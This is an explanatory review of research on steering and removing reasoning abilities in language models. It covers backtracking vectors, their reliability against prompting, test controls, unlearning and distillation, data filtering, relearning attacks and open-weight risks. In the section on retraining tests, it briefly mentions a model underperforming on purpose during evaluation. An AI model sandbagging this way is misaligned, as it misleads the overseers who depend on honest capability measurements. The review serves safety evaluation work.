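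Venhoff and colleagues tried their vectors on 50 new tasks. In models built on Llama and Qwen, adding the vectors increased backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and the testing of examples, and subtracting them reduced all three. This is good evidence that the vectors affect the text of the trace, but weaker evidence about reasoning, because the main results measure how much of a trace shows each behaviour, not whether the answers stayed correct. GPT-4o also labelled the behaviours, and the researchers noticed that it sometimes made mistakes.

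*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested whether a backtracking vector merely makes words like "wait" more likely, using a vector taken from a base model. The vector did not directly favour backtracking words, yet it made the reasoning-trained version of the model backtrack. Vectors from later layers did favour such words, but they steered the model less effectively.

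### Making a base model reason like its trained counterpart

If a base model already contains directions for backtracking and similar behaviours, steering at the right moments might recover much of what reasoning training adds. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by building a hybrid of a base model and a reasoning model. They used a small network called a sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in the reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories, then trained one steering vector per category for the base model. In the hybrid, the base model generates the text while the reasoning model processes the same text. The program steers the base model only when the two models would produce different next tokens. It uses the reasoning model's activations to determine the category and adds the matching vector to the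 base model.

The measure of success is the share of the gap that the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

On GSM8K, for example, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, the hybrid 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, so the hybrid recovered about 94% of the gap. In the four pairs whose reasoning model was trained by RL alone, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap over three mathematics tests. The program steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens in those pairs. In the other five pairs, whose reasoning models had learned wholly or partly by imitating worked traces, the average recovery was about 11%, even though the program steered a larger share of tokens.

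The 76% figure slightly overstates how well the method works, because some of the highest recoveries come from the smallest models, where the gap was only about 10 points. For the two largest RL pairs, recovery on the two harder tests was between 49% and 60%. That is still a large effect from a handful of vectors. To check what produced it, the researchers replaced the trained vectors with random ones of the same size. The hybrid then did worse than the base model, with recoveries of −28% and −13% in the two pairs tested, compared with about 77% for the full method. Choosing the category at random reduced recovery to between 20% and 28%.

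The result fits the view that a model mostly learns from RL when to use reasoning it could already produce. The hybrid is less impressive as a means of control, because it needs the finished reasoning model to determine when and how to steer, so nobody could use it to get reasoning from a base model that has no trained counterpart.

### How reliable is steering?

A steering vector that works on average can fail on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed this on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's attitudes and persona. They steered two chat models at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured, for each question, how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with steering strength. On several datasets, steering lowered the preference for almost half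 of the questions. The average effect can still be positive in such cases. For example, if steering raises the preference by 2 units on 60 questions and lowers it by 1 unit on 40, the mean effect is a rise of 0.8 units.

Part of the variation was unrelated to the trait. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was option A and others when it was option B, although the researchers had balanced the letters when they made the vectors. Vectors that worked well usually kept working when the prompt changed, but the effect was weaker on average. The failure rates come from 2023 and 2024 models choosing between two letters, so they don't carry over to backtracking in a long trace, but researchers studying backtracking still need to look at individual inputs.

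Testers can now identify in advance some steering vectors that are likely to work poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the differences between pairs of contrasting examples point in similar directions and the two groups of activations are clearly separate. But separation alone can be misleading. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examined activations for different kinds of reasoning and found that they were separated by the format of the tasks.

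#### Would a prompt do better?

A user has no reason to change a model's activations if a prompt can produce the same effect. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with steering, which changes the activations, on two Gemma models. They used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each layer they tested. A language model graded each response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these three grades, which is 0 if any of them is 0. Prompting averaged 0.89. Steering with a vector made by subtracting one average activation from another, broadly the method used for backtracking, scored 0.24. The best steering method, which trains its vector, scored 0.54. Prompting's lead was much larger on the bigger model.

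Wu and colleagues also found that responses became steadily less relevant to the instruction as they increased the steering strength, whichever method they used. When they steered layers nearer the input, the concept they were steering toward also eventually faded from the responses.

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes part of the ranking, arguing that sparse autoencoders, which scored 0.17 in *AxBench*, can outperform simple baselines. A bigger reservation is that the test suits prompts, since any chat model can mention a bridge when asked. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many reasoning behaviours resist control by prompting. Its steering vectors improved accuracy on MATH-500 and also helped two related models without being extracted again. *RealControlBench* (2026) lists several similar methods, including SEAL, which cuts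 redundant reasoning while improving accuracy. Prompting is probably better for controlling what a response talks about, while steering may have an advantage for habits such as backtracking. To settle this, researchers would need to compare the two on the same reasoning behaviour, with the same limit on lost accuracy.

### Controls for a sound test

Adding any large vector disturbs a model, and a disturbed model may hesitate and start again more often. A tester therefore needs to compare the steering vector with random vectors of equal size, at several strengths, on tasks that played no part in making it. In this invented example, the unsteered model spends 10% of its trace backtracking:

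| Strength | Backtracking, steering vector | Backtracking, random vectors | Score on unrelated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3% | 10% | 79% |
| −0.5 | 6% | 10% | 80% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 10% | 80% |
| 1 | 21% | 11% | 78% |
| 2 | 24% | 18% | 55% |

Between strengths of −1 and 1, the effect changes gradually with strength, is specific to the vector and has almost no side effects, so the user has control over that range. At a strength of 2, random vectors produce more than half of the increase, and the model has lost much of its competence. A tester who tried only that strength would have reported a large effect without noticing that most of it came from damage to the model.

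Testers should compare the steering vector with several random vectors. A steering vector no better than random would still beat all of five random vectors one time in six, and all of 19 one time in 20. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* used between 5 and 20 random vectors. The test of unrelated skills should cover ones that the tester has no reason to expect the vector to change, such as factual knowledge or coding. Testers should report the averages together with the number of tasks on which the behaviour moved the wrong way. The first study by Venhoff and colleagues used new tasks and steered in both directions, but its main results don't include comparisons with random vectors or tests of unrelated skills.

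Tests of instructions need equivalent controls. Any extra text may change the trace, so instead of a random vector, the tester can add an irrelevant instruction of the same length. To test for a graded effect, the tester can ask for one, two or four checks of the answer and count how many the model carries out. Yakovleva and colleagues tested for side effects by giving the model olympiad problems without the rule. They found that imitating GPT-5 did harm, although it had looked almost as good as the best method on ReasonIF.

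## Testing whether a reasoning ability can be removed

A steering vector that suppresses backtracking works only while someone applies it, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Claiming that an ability has been removed is a stronger claim. It means that the finished model no longer has the ability and that nobody can easily restore it. This is the hardest claim about control to test, because the evidence for it is a low score, which may only mean that the test did not bring the ability out. A workable standard is that restoring the ability should take as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. The standard can't require that the ability never return, because enough training can teach almost any model to multiply.

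### Retraining as a test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Measure the ability, and a range of others, in the original model.
2. Apply the removal method.
3. Measure again with strong elicitation, including new prompts, many attempts and follow-up questions.
4. Retrain the treated model on a small, fixed set of examples of the ability. Try several learning rates and record the best score at each stage.
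5. Give the same retraining to a comparison model that learned everything else but never saw the ability.

A single round of questions is too weak a test for the third step. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that many removal methods stopped working once the tester prompted the model to correct itself or put earlier conversation before the question. That study used only two models and multiple-choice questions. A model may also underperform on purpose, which is another reason to try hard to elicit the ability.

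In this invented example, two treated models and a comparison model retrain on multiplication problems. The figures are percentages of new problems solved.

| Retraining examples | Original | Treated model A | Treated model B | Never trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 85 | 38 | 4 | 3 |
| 100 | 86 | 72 | 11 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 84 | 42 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 88 | 87 | 81 | 80 |

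Before retraining, both treated models perform as poorly at multiplication as the model that never learned it. But model A reaches 38% after 10 examples, while the never-trained model needs 1,000, so most of A's ability was still present. Model B improves at almost the same rate as the never-trained model, as expected if the ability was removed. After 10,000 examples, the models perform similarly again because that much retraining teaches the ability from scratch. The test therefore has to use few enough examples to distinguish recovering an ability from learning it.

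Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use the term reachability for what such a test measures:

reach = the highest expected score that any allowed training method can get from a model within a given budget

Two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, both scored 3.5% on newly generated arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, the best run from one checkpoint scored 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%. Nobody had tried to remove an ability from either checkpoint, but a tester who saw only the 3.5% scores would have judged them equally incapable. Testers can try only some training methods, so a model may be able to reach a higher score than the best one they measure.

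### Unlearning and distillation

Unlearning is further training meant to remove an ability or a body of knowledge from a trained model. Most tests of unlearning try to remove facts, but Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, also tried to remove a skill. They trained small models on English text and arithmetic, then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. For comparison, they trained a model on extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

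One unlearning method trained the model to spread its probability evenly over possible answers to the forbidden problems. Accuracy fell to 1.3% on those problems and was 80% on the permitted ones, addition and subtraction. A second method, RMU, pushes the model's activations on forbidden problems in a random direction. Its accuracy was 6.8% on the forbidden problems and only 62% on the permitted ones. When Lee and colleagues retrained the models for up to 500 steps, the forbidden skills came back far faster than the comparison model learned them, although both methods had looked fairly successful before retraining.

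Another experiment shows why the first scores were misleading. The researchers trained the original model to copy the comparison model's outputs on both kinds of arithmetic until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. The copy still relearned multiplication and division quickly. When a model with random starting weights was trained to copy the same outputs, it then learned multiplication and division about as slowly as the comparison model did. Two models can therefore give the same answers even though one still has most of what it needs to multiply in its weights.

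This suggested using distillation after unlearning, which means training a new model to imitate the output probabilities of the existing one. After unlearning, the existing model's outputs no longer demonstrate the forbidden skill, so the new model cannot copy it. Distilled models relearned the skill much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and some came close to the comparison model. The result was weaker for RMU on arithmetic, probably because RMU had removed the skill less effectively before distillation.

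Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

A larger α destroys more of the old model and makes the repair take longer. They measured the benefit at a fixed amount of retraining as

robustness = (score after unlearning only − score after the full method) / (score after unlearning only − score of the never-trained model)

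If model A in the invented table had undergone only unlearning and model B the full method, robustness at 100 examples would be (72 − 11)/(72 − 9), or 97%. In the real experiments, the strongest setting matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. Making arithmetic harder to relearn took more damage than doing the same for language. An α of 0.2 was enough to make Korean noticeably harder for a model to relearn, but multiplication and division needed an α of at least 0.55.

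This is the clearest case of removing a reasoning-like skill from a finished model, but the models were tiny and the skill was narrow. The method was also used on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. It slowed relearning of that knowledge but lowered the average score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower score to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

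#### Newer methods

Researchers have tried to make unlearning last without a full distillation. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which retraining easily restores. Its method instead changes the minor components, which are harder to restore.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, consider how strongly new training examples would push on the weights that matter for the ability. For one small training step, roughly,

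gain in the ability ≤ step size × a constant × size of the push on those weights

Ordinary unlearning lowers a model's current score without necessarily weakening the training signal that would teach it the material later. One study showed this by applying several unlearning methods to a model that had never seen certain facts about a set of authors, then training the model on those facts. On a 0-to-1 measure of how readily the model reproduced the facts, its score rose from 0.032 to 0.257 after one method, RMU, and from 0.112 to 0.326 after another. The study's own method drives the inputs of selected neurons so far below zero that almost no training signal passes through, and it resisted later training better than the existing methods did.

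They also count an attack as successful only if the retrained model remains useful for other work. This rule makes sense for any retraining test, because a model that regains one skill by forgetting everything else has probably learned that skill from scratch. Both 2026 methods targeted knowledge, so it is unclear whether they would work on a way of reasoning.

### Leaving material out of training

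A developer can instead try to prevent a model from learning the ability. This works well for factual knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by later training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

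*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as the filtered model to match an ordinary model. Filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences.

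Neither study removed reasoning. The models in *Deep Ignorance* lacked dangerous information but could still use it when it appeared in the prompt. Reasoning would also be much harder to filter out than medical knowledge, because medical words are fairly easy to find, whereas step-by-step inference appears in texts as varied as recipes, court judgments and computer code.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, came closer to the question by training models of 100 million parameters on invented arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. During pretraining, the models saw problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but few or no problems in the other, and those had only two operations. The researchers then ran RL on 200,000 problems, half of them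 in the rare setting. RL did not transfer the models' skill to the rare setting when that setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When it had made up 1%, the models learned to solve even 20-operation problems there.

A filter that let through one part in a hundred would therefore have failed. The experiment also tested only RL, which needs an occasional success to build on. Someone who has worked solutions could supply the first successes directly, as Qu did with 100 examples in the experiment on strings of digits.

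### Separating reasoning from memorised content

If different weights support memory and reasoning, a developer might be able to edit one without affecting the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorised text from OLMo-2. They estimated how sharply the model's loss would change if its weights moved in each of many directions, averaged over about 20 million tokens of text. Directions the model uses for many kinds of text have a large effect on this average, while those it uses only to recite one passage have very little. The researchers deleted the directions with the smallest effect from three layers of the model.

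Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Memorised passages | 3–16% |

At least some of the losses in mathematics came from calculation errors. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same working as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. A tester who relied on mathematics scores would have counted this answer as evidence that reasoning had been removed, though only the final addition was wrong.

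The edit shows that a developer can reduce memorisation while largely keeping logical reasoning. The reverse looks much harder, because logical reasoning seems to depend on directions that many other tasks also use, and deleting those directions would probably damage the whole model. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect further training could bring some back.

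### How little training brings reasoning out

Removal also has to withstand attempts to restore the ability, and bringing out reasoning can take very little data. The s1 model needed only 1,000 worked examples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), RL on a single problem raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

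Many other single problems worked nearly as well. One asked for the wind speed that would put a given pressure on a sail, and the untrained model could usually do every step except the final cube root. The answer key was slightly wrong, giving 12.8 instead of about 12.7. The problem can't have taught the model much mathematics, so the training must mainly have made it use what it already knew.

Although the training data was a single example, the model attempted it 1,024 times in every step, or about two million times over 2,000 steps. Much of the improvement came from better presentation of answers. Only 60% of the untrained model's responses on MATH-500 put an answer in the required box. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for producing a readable answer, right or wrong, its score rose to about 65%. Rewarding correct answers to the sail problem added another 7 points. The original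 36% badly understated what the model could do, and a test of removal has to avoid this mistake.

The result depends heavily on the starting model. The large gains were in base models already strong in mathematics. Training Llama-3.2-3B on the same sail problem raised its average over six mathematics tests only from 17.5% to 19.0%. Training it on all 1,209 problems raised the average to 19.8%, so a shortage of examples was not the main obstacle.

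#### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when training does not specifically reward correct answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 but did not help a Llama model. It attributed this to contamination, since the test was probably in the Qwen model's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that rewarding wrong answers improved Qwen3-8B, while the scores of Llama and OLMo-2 models stayed low.

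Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues saw large gains on newly generated problems. They trained a later OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts that asked it to solve a mathematics problem but contained random tokens in place of the problem. The best of 32 runs raised its accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction to do mathematics, no run got above 23%. Earlier checkpoints gained little from random rewards, and the earliest gained little even from correct ones. Apparently, pretraining has to develop an ability first, but after that almost any training in the right direction can be enough to bring it out.

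#### Models that anyone can download

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can refuse requests to retrain it and can monitor how people use it, so suppressing an ability may be enough. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model, and the company can't recall the copies. Releasing only the base version of a model like Qwen2.5-Math would do little to stop people from using its reasoning ability, because they could bring it out by training the model on one problem with some computing time.

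Restricting access to training problems in a sensitive subject might not help much either, because *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that RL on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. Before releasing weights, a developer should therefore run brief RL on the model and treat the resulting performance as the minimum that users will get from it. The test should use as much retraining as a determined user could afford, which may be far more than 100 examples.

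### What else the model loses

Many tasks use the same reasoning, so removing one reasoning ability can damage others. Attempts to remove facts can also damage reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that RMU, an unlearning method, removed hazardous knowledge from a reasoning model's final answers, but the reasoning trace still revealed the correct option, and the model often reasoned worse afterwards. In models that handle images and text, *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that unlearning by changing the weights reduced reasoning ability on every set of tasks tested. A method that disturbed the reasoning trace directly sometimes left the model repeating "wait".

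Removing a skill unavoidably harms performance on tasks that depend on it. A model that can't multiply will also fail at areas and percentages, however cleanly the developer removed multiplication. Comparing the treated model with the never-trained model also helps separate these losses from damage caused by the removal method. Suppose the original model solves 80% of a set of school word problems, the never-trained model 55% and the treated model 50%. Losing multiplication then accounts for 25 points of the drop, and damage from the removal method accounts for the other 5.

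Detecting damage of that size takes a large test. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared an existing unlearning method with an improved version on 13 measures of general ability and found no difference larger than 1.2 standard errors. But one of the tests, HumanEval, has only 164 programming problems. The score on it fell by 3.7 points, from 45.1% to 41.5%, and the standard error of the difference was about 5.5 points, so the test could easily have missed a real loss of 5 points. With 5,000 problems, the standard error would be about 1 point. Both models had also undergone unlearning, so comparing them can't show how much ability they had lost relative to the original model.
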